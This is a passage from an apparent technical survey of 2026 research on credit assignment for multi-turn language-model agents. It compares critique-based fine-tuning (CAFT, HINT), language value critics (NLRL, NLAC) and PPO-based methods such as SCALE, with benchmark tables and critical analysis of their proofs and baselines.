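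These experiments are not direct evidence against written critiques, because the feedback in them was error messages, failed tests and correct solutions. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, compared giving the teacher a reference solution with giving it a critique. They marked the first error in failed answers to logic and maths problems, then measured how much more the teacher's predictions shifted there than at correct parts of the same answer. With a reference solution, a 1.7B teacher's predictions shifted hardly more at errors than elsewhere. With a critique by GPT-5.2, the extra shift was 0.75 to 0.99 standard deviations, and the probability moved away from the mistaken text.

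GPT-5.2 had worked from the same reference solution, so the critique added no outside facts about the problem. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes reasoning, which a model does when it writes a critique but not when it scores an answer in one pass. Shan and colleagues make much the same argument for critics that reason before giving a value. The size of the effect depends on the quality of the critique. When the 1.7B model criticised its own answers, it came close to a real error in only about a fifth of them, and the extra shift fell to between 0.16 and 0.25.

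### Learning to write the critique: CAFT

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train multi-turn agents directly on critiques. Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), is supervised learning, though it can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The agent makes 16 attempts at each training task. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every turn with access to privileged information, such as the reference actions and the simulated customer's script. For each serious mistake $a_t$, the expert writes a one-sentence critique $c_t$ and a corrected action $\tilde{a}_t$.

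The usual way to use such corrections is to delete the mistake and train the agent to produce $\tilde{a}_t$ from the history $h_t$. CAFT keeps the mistake, adds a fixed note $\rho$ saying that it was wrong, and trains the agent to explain it before correcting it:

$$(h_t,\, a_t,\, \rho) \;\rightarrow\; (c_t,\, \tilde{a}_t).$$

In the shop example, the prompt would include the change the agent submitted too early. The target would be a sentence such as "I submitted the change without asking about other items", followed by the question the agent should have asked. CAFT also trains on the agent's own correct turns, at a tenth of the weight.

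After training, no note arrives to say that an action was wrong. The agent has to turn its practice at explaining mistakes into not making them, and nothing in the objective guarantees that it will. Zeng and colleagues have no theory of why it works, but the results are consistent. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks from WebShop and from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench:

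| Benchmark | Agent | Before training | Corrected action only | Critique only | CAFT (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| τ²-bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| τ²-bench | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| τ²-bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
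| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

CAFT beats training on corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 points. The gain is 27 points for Nemotron on WebShop and averages 5.6 across the other seven cases. The evaluation uses only 60 τ²-bench tasks and 100 WebShop tasks, so individual gains of one to three points mean little. It is more impressive that CAFT does better in all eight cases.

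The critique alone also beats the corrected action alone every time. A critique often implies the right action, so this doesn't show that agents learn without being told what to do. For example, "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color" implies that the agent should have selected the color first. But a critique may also teach the rule behind the correction, which applies to more situations than the corrected action does. In RLTF, predicting critiques also worked better than distilling revisions on all three puzzles.

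CAFT depends heavily on what the expert knows. When the expert lacked the privileged information, success on τ²-bench fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller agents. The smallest agent scored 34.2%, slightly less than when it was trained only on an informed expert's corrected actions. The expert's size may matter less, as Gemma 4 31B improved by 4.3 and 7.9 points when it criticised its own attempts with access to the privileged information. So CAFT suits tasks for which someone has already written down the right actions, and is less promising for tasks that only have a test at the end.

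The natural alternative is to imitate the expert's own successful attempts. On WebShop, this led to success rates of only 15% to 19%, because the agents copied the expert's searching but never bought anything. On τ²-bench, imitation did slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models. After 300 steps of GRPO, starting from a CAFT-trained model gave a success rate about five points higher than starting from an imitation-trained or untrained one, though Zeng and colleagues tried this with only one agent.

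### What changes over many turns

An agent that trains itself with a teacher like SDPO's needs no expert, but the teacher's information has to suit the turn it is judging. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first gave the teacher another model's complete successful attempt at the same task. This reduced a 4B agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 27.2% to 22.5%. They think the teacher favoured whatever the successful agent did next, even when the student's conversation had gone differently.

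Their own method, HINT, has the policy read its finished attempt and write a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher then re-scores a turn with only that turn's diagnosis, the environment's response and the final outcome. Liu and colleagues also tried two other uses of the same diagnoses, which makes this one of the most direct tests of whether to keep a critique's content:

| Training of the 4B agent | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | WebShop |
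|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Imitating the corrected action | 29.1% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| One reward per turn, derived from the teacher | 31.4% | 17.5% | 60.1% |
| GRPO, eight attempts per task | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| HINT, one attempt per task | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

Reducing the teacher's judgment to one reward per turn loses 2 to 9 points, which supports keeping the full judgment. Imitating the corrections does worse still. Corrected actions worked fairly well in CAFT, but they came from an expert that knew the answers. One of the researchers checked 75 of HINT's diagnoses by hand and found about a third wrong or useless. Imitation trains the policy to copy a wrong correction exactly, while a teacher that has only read the correction may still give sensible probabilities. The per-turn reward and imitation variants had only one training run each, and HINT's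 lead over GRPO on τ-bench is small.

The diagnoses helped most where the environment's feedback was misleading. In one attempt, the agent made up a customer's name instead of asking for it, and the tool returned only an error saying it could not find the user. The teacher concentrated its correction on the name when given just this error, but on the choice to call the tool when given the diagnosis. The critic has to read the whole attempt because feedback limited to the immediate result would mark the shop's premature modification as correct, as TRCA's tests would.

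In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the policy reviews the whole of a failed attempt, picks at most three turns that contributed to the failure, writes feedback on each, and learns from the teacher only on those turns. A 4B agent trained this way reached 41.9% on multi-turn function calling and 18.5% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps. GRPO reached 31.6% and 7.5%, and SDPO applied to the whole attempt reached 30.8% and 9.7%. In a separate test on function calling, feedback just before the chosen turn raised the success rate by 8.7 points, while the same feedback at the start of the attempt raised it by 2.7. SDPO's lower scores here may therefore be due more to where the feedback was placed than to the use of a self-teacher.

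A critic that reads the whole attempt may also fault the agent for not using information it didn't have yet, a risk that Venkatraman and colleagues raised about self-distillation. For example, it may write that the agent should have looked up the second item at turn 2, before the customer had mentioned it. Liu and colleagues found this kind of error among their faulty diagnoses. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a 4B agent trained to match a teacher that had extra information became close to random within 40 steps and its reward fell to zero. According to the paper, the agent could not reproduce the teacher's choices without that information, so it spread its probability over many tokens.

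A more cautious design uses the outcome to determine whether to encourage an attempt, and the teacher only to determine which tokens matter most. *AHEAD* (2026) does this for multi-turn agents by rescaling GRPO's advantages within fixed limits. *What and When to Distill* (2026) also uses its teacher to refine an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, and reports success rates of 90.0% on ALFWorld and 80.1% on WebShop. This design limits the damage from a bad critique, but rescaling GRPO's advantages can't help when every attempt in a group fails.

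## Critics that predict outcomes in words: NLRL and NLAC

The judges in CriticSearch and TARL, and the models that write critiques for RLTF and CAFT, are never trained on whether outcomes proved their judgments right. They rely on what they learned in earlier training, often with help from a reference answer. A value critic predicts the outcome partway through an attempt and is then trained on later outcomes. Natural Language Reinforcement Learning (NLRL) and Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC) train critics in much the same way, but these critics write their predictions in words. NLRL introduced the idea on small games, and NLAC adapted it to customer service agents that talk to people and call tools.

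### NLRL: a value function made of text

A scalar value averages the rewards of every future that could follow from a state. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this average leaves out why the state is good or bad. They replace it with a language value function,

$$V^L_\pi(s_t) = D_L\big((a_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, \ldots) \sim P_\pi \,\big|\, s_t\big),$$

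where $P_\pi$ is the distribution of futures under the policy and $D_L$ turns that distribution into a written description.

To learn such descriptions, they need text versions of the operations in TD learning. Their language TD estimate is

$$V^L_\pi(s_t) \approx G_1\Big(\big\{G_2\big(d_n,\, V^L_\pi(s^n_{t+1})\big)\big\}_{n=1}^{K}\Big),$$

where $d_n$ describes the $n$-th of $K$ steps sampled from the same state. $G_2$ is a prompt that asks a language model to combine this description with the written evaluation of the next state. It plays the role of the plus sign in $r + \gamma V(s')$. $G_1$ is a prompt that merges the $K$ results into one evaluation, which corresponds to taking their average.

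Before turn 3 in the shop example, the agent would submit the modification in some of the sampled steps and ask about further changes in others. A good merged evaluation would be that asking usually leads to both exchanges, while submitting now usually prevents the second one.

In a Monte Carlo version, $G_1$ summarises several complete attempts. In both versions, the critic learns by supervised training to write the merged evaluation from the state alone. To improve the policy, a language model reads the evaluations of several candidate actions, reasons about them and picks the best. The policy learns to reproduce this reasoning and the chosen action.

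### Tests on mazes and board games

Feng and colleagues first tried the idea on two mazes, using GPT-4o mini without training it further. Having the model evaluate each possible move before choosing one raised its average reward from −27.3 to −18.3 in the first maze but lowered it from −27.1 to −33.6 in the second. When the evaluations also drew on eight simulated continuations of three steps each, the average rose in both mazes, to −11.2 and −12.2.

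Natural Language Reinforcement Learning (NLRL) trained an 8B Llama model as a critic for Breakthrough, a board game with pawns, on a 5×5 board. A 70B Llama model wrote the target evaluations by merging sampled continuations of the game. On positions not used in training, the 8B critic correctly identified the side with the advantage more than 85% of the time. The best untrained model, in a comparison that included GPT-4o and the 70B model, reached 61%, and guessing would give 50%. The small critic could outperform the model that wrote its targets because the targets contained information from actual play. The test scored only the choice of side, so it provides little evidence about whether the written reasons were right.

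The complete method, which trains a critic and a policy together, raised an 8B model's win rate at tic-tac-toe from about 0.4 to 0.9 against an opponent that moves at random, and it outperformed PPO. The same settings also worked on FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes. The method learned faster and more steadily there than RAGEN, which trains language agents by conventional reinforcement learning.

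Training was unstable until Feng and colleagues made two changes. The critic produced unfounded evaluations of moves that were not in its training data, so they let the policy choose only among moves it already tended to propose. The critic also got worse at evaluating positions from a few iterations earlier, so they trained it on the combined data from the last three iterations. One of the main arguments for written values is that they can point to actions the policy would not have found by sampling. The first change weakens this argument, because the critic in this version of NLRL can only help choose among moves the policy already tends to propose.

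### Why summarising many attempts scales poorly

In tic-tac-toe, each training iteration collected 512 games, and every move the agent made required five more games, played to the end from the same position. That is up to 12,800 extra games per iteration, which is manageable because each lasts only a few moves. In a 50-turn agent task, evaluating one attempt with five continuations from every turn would take about 6,100 further turns.

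$G_1$ also has to take all the continuations in a single prompt. Agent runs in *Interlock* average 84,300 tokens, so five full transcripts would come to more than 400,000. Language TD shortens the continuations but still needs several from the same state, and a recorded conversation contains only one. Generating the others would require restoring the shop's database and the simulated customer to that state each time.

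Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of calling language models kept their experiments small. Hong and colleagues, who developed NLAC, consider this kind of enumeration impractical for dialogue because there are too many possible messages and too many possible replies to list.

### NLAC: learning to write one possible future

NLAC's critic learns to write a short description of one possible future, including whether the attempt succeeds, rather than a single summary of every future. Its descriptions for the same action can differ, and ideally each kind of future appears as often as it really happens. The idea comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their average. Hong and colleagues call this part of the critic a language successor model and write it as $M(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$.

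Its training target comes from a language Bellman backup, which needs only one recorded turn. The model reads the state that followed the action and predicts a future from there, $d_{t+1}$. A second prompt then combines the observed response with this prediction:

$$d_t = B(r_t,\, s_{t+1},\, d_{t+1}), \qquad d_{t+1} \sim M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}).$$

The combined text gives more emphasis to what happens soon, as a discount does for numbers. As in ArCHer, $\bar\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of the model. The critic's loss is

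$$\mathcal{L}_1 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}_L M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)\,\big\|\, M_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}_L M_{\bar\theta}$ is the distribution of these combined texts. In practice, training raises the probability that the critic will write the target text after seeing only the history and the action.

Suppose the critic at first expects the early modification in the shop to end well. In the recorded turn 4, the customer brings up a second item after the order has already changed, so the target for that turn describes a second request that the agent can't fulfil. Once the critic has learned this, its prediction from the state after turn 3 will include the failed request. The next time turn 3 is sampled from the replay buffer, its target will combine the tool's success message with this prediction. The critic then learns that the modification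 will go through but the second exchange will fail. The prediction of failure moves back one turn at a time, as a low value does in ordinary TD learning.

If one customer in ten drops the second exchange, about a tenth of the targets should describe a good outcome, and a well-trained critic should predict one about a tenth of the time. The averaging that $G_1$ had to do within a prompt now happens across training examples.

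Backing up predictions as text can lose details. The prompt specifies a few sentences at most, and each backup rewrites the previous summary, so a detail from turn 40 may have to survive dozens of rewrites to reach the critique of turn 3. A scalar critic can also make errors at every backup, but not by omitting facts from a summary.

### From the prediction to a better action

An evaluator reads $k$ predicted futures and judges whether the action was the best choice. Hong and colleagues set $k = 1$ in their experiments, so the critic writes its prediction and verdict together. The output has a "Future" section and an "Optimality" section. The "Optimality" section contains a yes or a no and, for a no, one sentence on how to improve the action.

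The training targets use the same format, so the critic also learns to imitate verdicts that the model wrote after seeing the environment's response. The final reward can appear in those targets, but no term in the loss measures whether a verdict was correct. In GenAC, by contrast, the critic's reward depends directly on the accuracy of its forecast.

A third prompt shows the model its action and the critique and asks for a replacement, $a^r_t$. The policy's loss is then

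$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \pi_\theta(a^r_t \mid s_t),$$

which trains it to produce the replacement without seeing the critique. The revision can go through several rounds, but the experiments use one. A single language model plays every role under different prompts, so both losses update the same weights.

In the paper's version of the shop example, the customer opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges", so the mistake at turn 3 is foreseeable from the conversation so far. In the revised action, the agent asks before the tool call whether the customer has other *orders* to modify, but the problem is other items in the same order. A customer with only one order could truthfully say no and still lose the second exchange. The policy learns this wording anyway, because $\mathcal{L}_2$ does not weight revisions by how well they work.

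RLTF, by contrast, weights each revision by its reward, so a revision at turn 3 would require running the revised conversation. NLAC avoids this by using its critic. It can return to a state from an old attempt, have the current policy propose a new action there, and criticise that action without interacting with the environment. A critique of a finished attempt, like those in HINT, applies only to the actions the agent took. SDPO also trains a model on the judgments of a copy that has seen feedback, but that feedback comes from a finished attempt.

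Another advantage of NLAC is that its critic uses only the history, so it is less likely to blame the agent for lacking information that came up later. Its training targets did use later events, though. Reasoning models need an extra step, because the reasoning behind a target often mentions the next observation directly. Hong and colleagues ask the model to rewrite such reasoning so that it infers the observation instead. This removes the leaked information from the text, but it may also teach the critic to predict events with more confidence than the history justifies.

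NLAC also favours recorded turns with a high critic loss when it samples from the replay buffer. Many actions in failed attempts are fine, and an outcome that the critic predicted badly may help identify one that wasn't. The preference is mild. With the priority exponent set to 0.1, a turn with ten times the loss is sampled only about 1.3 times as often.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Hong and colleagues prove that NLAC converges to the best possible policy, but the assumptions do most of the work. The proof relates the critic's text to successor features, an established idea in reinforcement learning. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of numbers that describe a state, such as how many of the customer's exchanges have gone through. The successor features of an action are the discounted sum of $\phi$ over the present and expected future states. They satisfy

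$$\Psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = \phi(s)\cdot w$, then $Q^\pi(s,a) = \Psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$. The successor features $\Psi^\pi$ therefore give a critic all the information it needs to compute $Q$. The assumption about the reward is fairly mild, since the features can include success itself.

The second assumption is much stronger. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the internal representation from which the critic generates its text. Hong and colleagues assume that the language Bellman backup produces the same distribution of texts as the representation

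$$\phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big].$$

A standard argument shows that repeated updates converge to the successor features under two conditions. When a prompt merges two passages of text, their underlying representations must add together with exactly the right discount, and different representations must always lead to different text.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may look strong, but argue that the prompt already tells the model to combine the observed step with the predicted future. However, a language model told to emphasise the near future may not multiply a representation by 0.95. The assumption also makes the descriptions depend only on *average* features. A guaranteed half refund and an even chance of a full refund or none could have the same average features, but they call for different descriptions.

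The proof then has to connect critiques to values. Hong and colleagues assume that the critiques of different actions in a state can be put in order, for example by how positive they sound. Their theorem states that some monotonic function $g$ converts a critique into the true $Q$. If so, a more positive critique would never belong to a worse action. The function they give is

$$g(Q_L) = f_Q^{-1}(Q_L)\cdot w,$$

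where $Q_L$ is the critique and $f_Q$ is the process that turns the representation into text. This function works backwards from the critique to the representation and then computes the value. It can exist only if the critique preserves everything that affects the value, so a few sentences would have to distinguish a 60% chance of success from a 61% chance.

Even then, the proof doesn't show that $g$ is monotonic, because none of its steps involves the ordering of the critiques. A critic could write "Yes" about actions that fail and "No" about actions that succeed. Every step of the proof would still hold with a $g$ that maps these words to the correct values, but ranking the critiques by how positive they sound would put the worst actions first. The theorem therefore assumes that text rankings preserve value rankings.

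Convergence to the best policy also requires the refinement step to produce a strictly better action whenever one exists. Hong and colleagues define this step as an oracle whose revised action has a critique at least as good as the original's. An oracle that always returned the original action would meet this definition, but the policy would never improve. With a single round of revision, the critic never evaluates the revised action, so the experiments don't test even their weaker condition.

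The theory still usefully describes what the prompts would have to achieve. Experiments are needed to test whether the critic's judgments track real values.

### Results with 7B and 32B models

Hong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, on three kinds of task. In Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 500 objects that were not in its training set. For τ-bench, they built 2,500 retail scenarios for training and tested on 500 new retail scenarios and 500 airline ones. They didn't train any method on airline scenarios. GPT-5 answered the agent's questions in Twenty Questions and played the customers in τ-bench. Because the τ-bench scenarios are new, the scores on them aren't comparable with TARL's or HINT's.

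The table gives averages over three runs. Each ablation removes one part of NLAC. In one, the model revises its action after reading four complete attempts instead of a critique. In the other, the critic judges four sampled actions, and the policy imitates the one with the most positive critique.

| Method | Twenty Questions, 7B | Twenty Questions, 32B | Retail, 7B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 7B | Airline, 32B |
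|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful attempts | 12.6% | 22.0% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| PPO | 17.2% | 24.0% | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 25.6% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| NLRL | 25.8% | 31.8% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Revision without the critic | 12.4% | 26.8% | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Critic without revision | 24.2% | 31.4% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
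| NLAC | 26.0% | 32.1% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

NLAC has the best score in every column. Its lead is clearest on retail with the 7B model, where it beats PPO by 11 points and GRPO by 10. At 32B, it leads PPO by only 4 points on retail and 2 on airline. With 500 scenarios, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of scenarios alone, so these smaller leads are weak evidence. The paper's claim of a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning on retail fits the 7B results, but at 32B the improvement over PPO is about 8%.

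Comparing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can't establish whether written critiques help less as models get larger, because QwQ-32B also had reasoning training and the smaller model did not. NLAC's lead over GRPO on Twenty Questions also hardly narrowed, from 7.6 points with the smaller model to 6.5 with the larger one. NLRL did almost as well as NLAC on that task, although it effectively used four times as many samples.

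On τ-bench, NLRL did worse than PPO on retail at both model sizes. Hong and colleagues found that NLRL's evaluations were almost always positive, which gave the policy little to improve on. They suggest this happened because four attempts in a prompt were too few to capture how the environment behaves, and because instruction-tuned models tend to be agreeable.

GPT-5, prompted without training, scored 0.44 on retail and 0.32 on airline. The 32B model beat both scores after training with either NLAC or PPO. On hard maths problems, the 7B model reached 56.2% with NLAC and 52.5% with GRPO, while the 32B model reached 72.7% with NLAC and 73.4% with PPO. These problems take a single response, so the critic has no later turns to predict and only judges whether the answer is correct.

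Two ablations give better evidence of why NLAC works. When the critic only chose among sampled actions, retail scores were 0.29 at 7B and 0.51 at 32B, slightly below PPO's. On this task, then, the written judgments were no more useful than ordinary reinforcement learning for picking good actions. Using the judgments to revise the action added 13 points at 7B and 5 at 32B. Revision without the critic also did poorly, so the gain needed both the critic and revision. Neither ablation used an untrained critic, so it is uncertain how much $\mathcal{L}_1$ contributes to the policy.

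Comparing NLAC with ArCHer, or with another off-policy value critic over turns, would have been more useful than comparing it with PPO. PPO's critic in these experiments estimates a value at every token from complete, newly sampled attempts. NLAC evaluates whole turns, learns by TD from replayed data, writes text instead of a number, and replaces the policy gradient with imitation of revised actions. ArCHer also evaluates whole turns and learns by TD from replayed data, and it had already beaten token-level PPO on a version of Twenty Questions. Some of NLAC's advantage over PPO may therefore not come from using language.

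### Accurate predictions and useful advice

On retail, NLAC's advantage over PPO may come more from the advice in its critiques than from accurate values, since the critic did no better than PPO when it only selected actions. On Twenty Questions, though, selection alone beat PPO by about 7 points at both sizes.

NLAC's training puts little direct pressure on accuracy, because the critic learns to reproduce every word of a target and most of those words have little to do with whether the attempt will succeed. Relying on only one predicted future may also make its verdicts less reliable. In the shop, a critic that predicts a customer who drops the second exchange could approve of the early modification, even if it assigns such customers a low probability. Hong and colleagues found one predicted future ($k = 1$) sufficient for their tasks but suggest that less predictable environments may need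 more.

Even accurate predictions don't guarantee useful advice. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) point out that a separately trained critic can write correct feedback that doesn't help the policy. They reward the critic when the policy's revised answer is correct. On a set of maths problems, accuracy was 46.6% with this method, compared with 39.6% for a trained policy that used feedback from a fixed critic. All their tasks consist of a single question. In a 50-turn task, rewarding the critic for its advice at turn 3 would bring back the original credit assignment problem.

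### Sample efficiency and the eventual collapse

NLAC can learn from old attempts, so it should need less new interaction. In Hong and colleagues' learning curves, it converges in fewer samples than PPO. Using fewer samples matters most when each attempt involves a slow environment or a paid simulator like GPT-5.

In the main comparison, every method gets the same 30,720 gradient steps. This equals 30 iterations of 1,024 examples, so it presumably counts examples rather than weight updates. The count also omits much of NLAC's computation, since the model must write a predicted future, a target, a critique and a revised action for each example.

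All of the NLAC training runs eventually collapsed, with training scores falling to 0. Hong and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The language Bellman backup and the refinement step depend on the model following detailed instructions, but neither loss trains it to follow them. As the weights change, the model gets worse at both the backup and the refinement. Because its outputs from these steps are the targets for the next update, worse outputs can degrade the model further. The slowly updated copy of the model only delays the effect on the critic's targets.

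The reported results come from runs that stopped before forgetting became noticeable. Hong and colleagues also tried adding two penalties that keep the model's outputs under the backup and refinement prompts close to those of the original model. The penalties prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training did little to improve the final scores, so they left the penalties out of the standard method.

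Hong and colleagues also tried training the refinement step with reinforcement learning, adding a bonus when the revised action beat the original. This brought only marginal gains and required fresh attempts from the current policy, which gives up much of the benefit of replay. The standard method therefore relies on the base model's existing ability to turn a critique into a better action. They expect this to fail on tasks that are too complex, and suggest breaking such tasks into smaller ones.

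## Which critic finds the turn that decided the outcome

Most of the evidence so far compares trained policies, but two training methods usually differ in more than how well they assign credit. A more direct test is whether a critic can identify the turn that decided an outcome many turns later. Value critics and written critiques need different things to do this.

A value critic learns from differences between outcomes, so it needs both successes and failures. At turn 3 in the shop example, asking about other changes leads to success far more often than modifying the order immediately. If two actions succeed 60% and 10% of the time, it takes about five attempts with each to separate the rates by two standard errors. If the agent is so weak that the rates are 2% and 1%, it takes about 1,200 attempts with each. A critic can generalise between similar states, which reduces the number of attempts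 needed in both cases. But if no attempt succeeds, the critic learns to predict 0 everywhere, and every turn gets a credit of 0.

A written critique can work on the first failure if the model can already recognise the mistake. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this while training a 1.5B agent. In the first iteration, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. The researchers asked an off-the-shelf model for the probability that each step had made progress, and added the standardised probabilities to the GRPO advantages. These probabilities resemble CriticSearch's marks more than a full critique, but like a critique, they rely on the model's prior knowledge. The success rate rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop.

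In the ALFWorld groups where no attempt succeeded, steps that went somewhere new or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth. The prompt had told the model that useful new moves count as progress, so part of the knowledge behind these scores came from the researchers.

On WebShop, the untrained agent usually chose the wrong options and bought the wrong product, so the critic sensibly gave those steps low scores and gave searching and going back high ones. Using the scores directly would teach the agent to browse more and buy less, although it can only succeed by buying. Fan and colleagues noticed this problem before the first update and compared each step's score only with those of other steps of the same kind.

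### A PPO critic's rankings far from the end

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested an ordinary PPO critic by replaying decisions from ALFWorld and WebShop. They went back to a point partway through an attempt, sampled several candidate actions, and played the attempt out to the end several times from each one. They averaged the results to get a measured value for each action, then checked whether the critic ranked each pair of actions in the same order as the measured values. The critic's score for an action was the immediate reward plus the critic's discounted forecast for the next state.

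They divided the decision points into thirds by the number of turns remaining. With more turns remaining, the critic's ranking matched the measured order less often, and its explained variance fell. In the third furthest from the end, its agreement with the measured order was close to chance. Agreement improved unevenly during training, while the critic's loss fell and then rose. Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness in an ordinary critic's step-by-step credit on maths problems.

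Some of the disagreement probably comes from the test itself. Early actions often matter less because the agent has time to recover, and a few replays can't reliably rank two similar actions. If the true success rates are 55% and 50% and each action gets eight replays, even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about 60% of the time, excluding ties. So the test shows that a PPO critic gives little usable guidance about early actions, but not how much of the disagreement comes from the critic's errors.

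### SCALE: a second forecast, weighted by its accuracy

Liu and colleagues respond with a method called SCALE, which adds a second output to the critic. The first output still predicts the return. The second, $P$, predicts whether the attempt will succeed, and it learns from the final result with the cross-entropy loss normally used for yes-or-no predictions. With $p_t$ as the forecast before turn $t$, and the actual outcome $S$ in place of the last forecast, the success credit is

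$$\hat{A}^S_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda_S^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}).$$

This is GAE without a discount. SCALE adds it to the usual advantage $\hat{A}^V_t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^V_t + \beta\, c\, \hat{A}^S_t.$$

The weight $c$ measures how reliable the critic's success forecasts were on the latest batch. It is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. The first is the explained variance, and the second compares the critic's mean squared error with the error from always forecasting the batch's average success rate. Every token in a turn receives the same $\hat{A}_t$, and the rest of PPO is unchanged.

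Suppose a quarter of the attempts succeed. Always forecasting 25% would give an error of 0.1875. If the critic's error is 0.15, its second score is 0.2. If its forecasts are also right on average, its explained variance is 0.2 too, so the weight $c$ is 0.04. The weight is then the square of the explained variance, so a critic that explains half the variance has a weight of only 0.25.

Every turn in the batch gets the same weight, so a critic that forecasts well near the end but ranks early actions at random could get a high weight, which would also apply to the early actions. In the paper's theory, the success credit is guaranteed to order two actions correctly on average only if their true success rates differ by more than about twice the critic's largest error. If errors can reach 0.1, the rates must differ by more than about 0.2.

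The table gives success rates on the first three benchmarks and average scores over four attempts on AppWorld and BFCL-v4, a test of multi-turn function calling. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Policy | PPO | GRPO | Best other baseline | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 72.8 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.4 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9 | 21.1 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
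| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 49.1 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 66.1 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| AppWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 | 30.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 49.1 |
| BFCL-v4 | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| BFCL-v4 | Qwen3-8B | 36.3 | 37.8 | 47.3 | 51.8 |

The paper reports a gain of up to 4.1 points over the best baseline, reached on WebShop with the 7B policy. The gains over PPO range from 9.5 to 42.5 points. Ordinary PPO beats GRPO in only two of the ten settings, so a value critic is no advantage in itself.

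Some of the baseline scores may not come from new runs. The PPO scores for the 1.5B policy are identical, on every type of ALFWorld task, to figures that Fan and colleagues attribute to the original GiGPO paper. The GRPO scores on ALFWorld and WebShop match those reported with HCAPO. Although the paper describes a shared budget, these matches make it harder to be sure that all the methods had it.

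The ablations with Qwen3-8B are more informative:

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| SCALE without the success forecast | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| Success forecast trained but not used for credit | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| Success credit from one-step changes only | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Success credit without the reliability weight | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| Full SCALE | 51.8 | 49.1 |

About half of SCALE's gain over PPO remains when the success forecast is removed, and the paper doesn't explain where that half comes from. Basing credit on the change in the forecast from one turn to the next does worse than using no success credit. This fits the replay test, because the forecasts are too noisy to compare consecutive turns. SCALE works better when it spreads each change over earlier turns, but this makes the credit less specific to any one turn.

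Liu and colleagues show that SCALE's critic has higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks. They don't report results from the replay test for SCALE, so it is unclear whether its critic ranks early actions any better.

Very different sources of credit lead to similar results across papers. With a 1.5B policy, SCALE reached 93.4% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on WebShop. TRCA, which uses fixed tests written by a language model, reached 92.0% and 78.4%. Fan and colleagues added the yes-or-no judge to GraphGPO and reached 94.0% and 75.9%. The set-ups differ, so these results don't show which of the three is best, but they don't suggest a large advantage for either kind of critic on short tasks.

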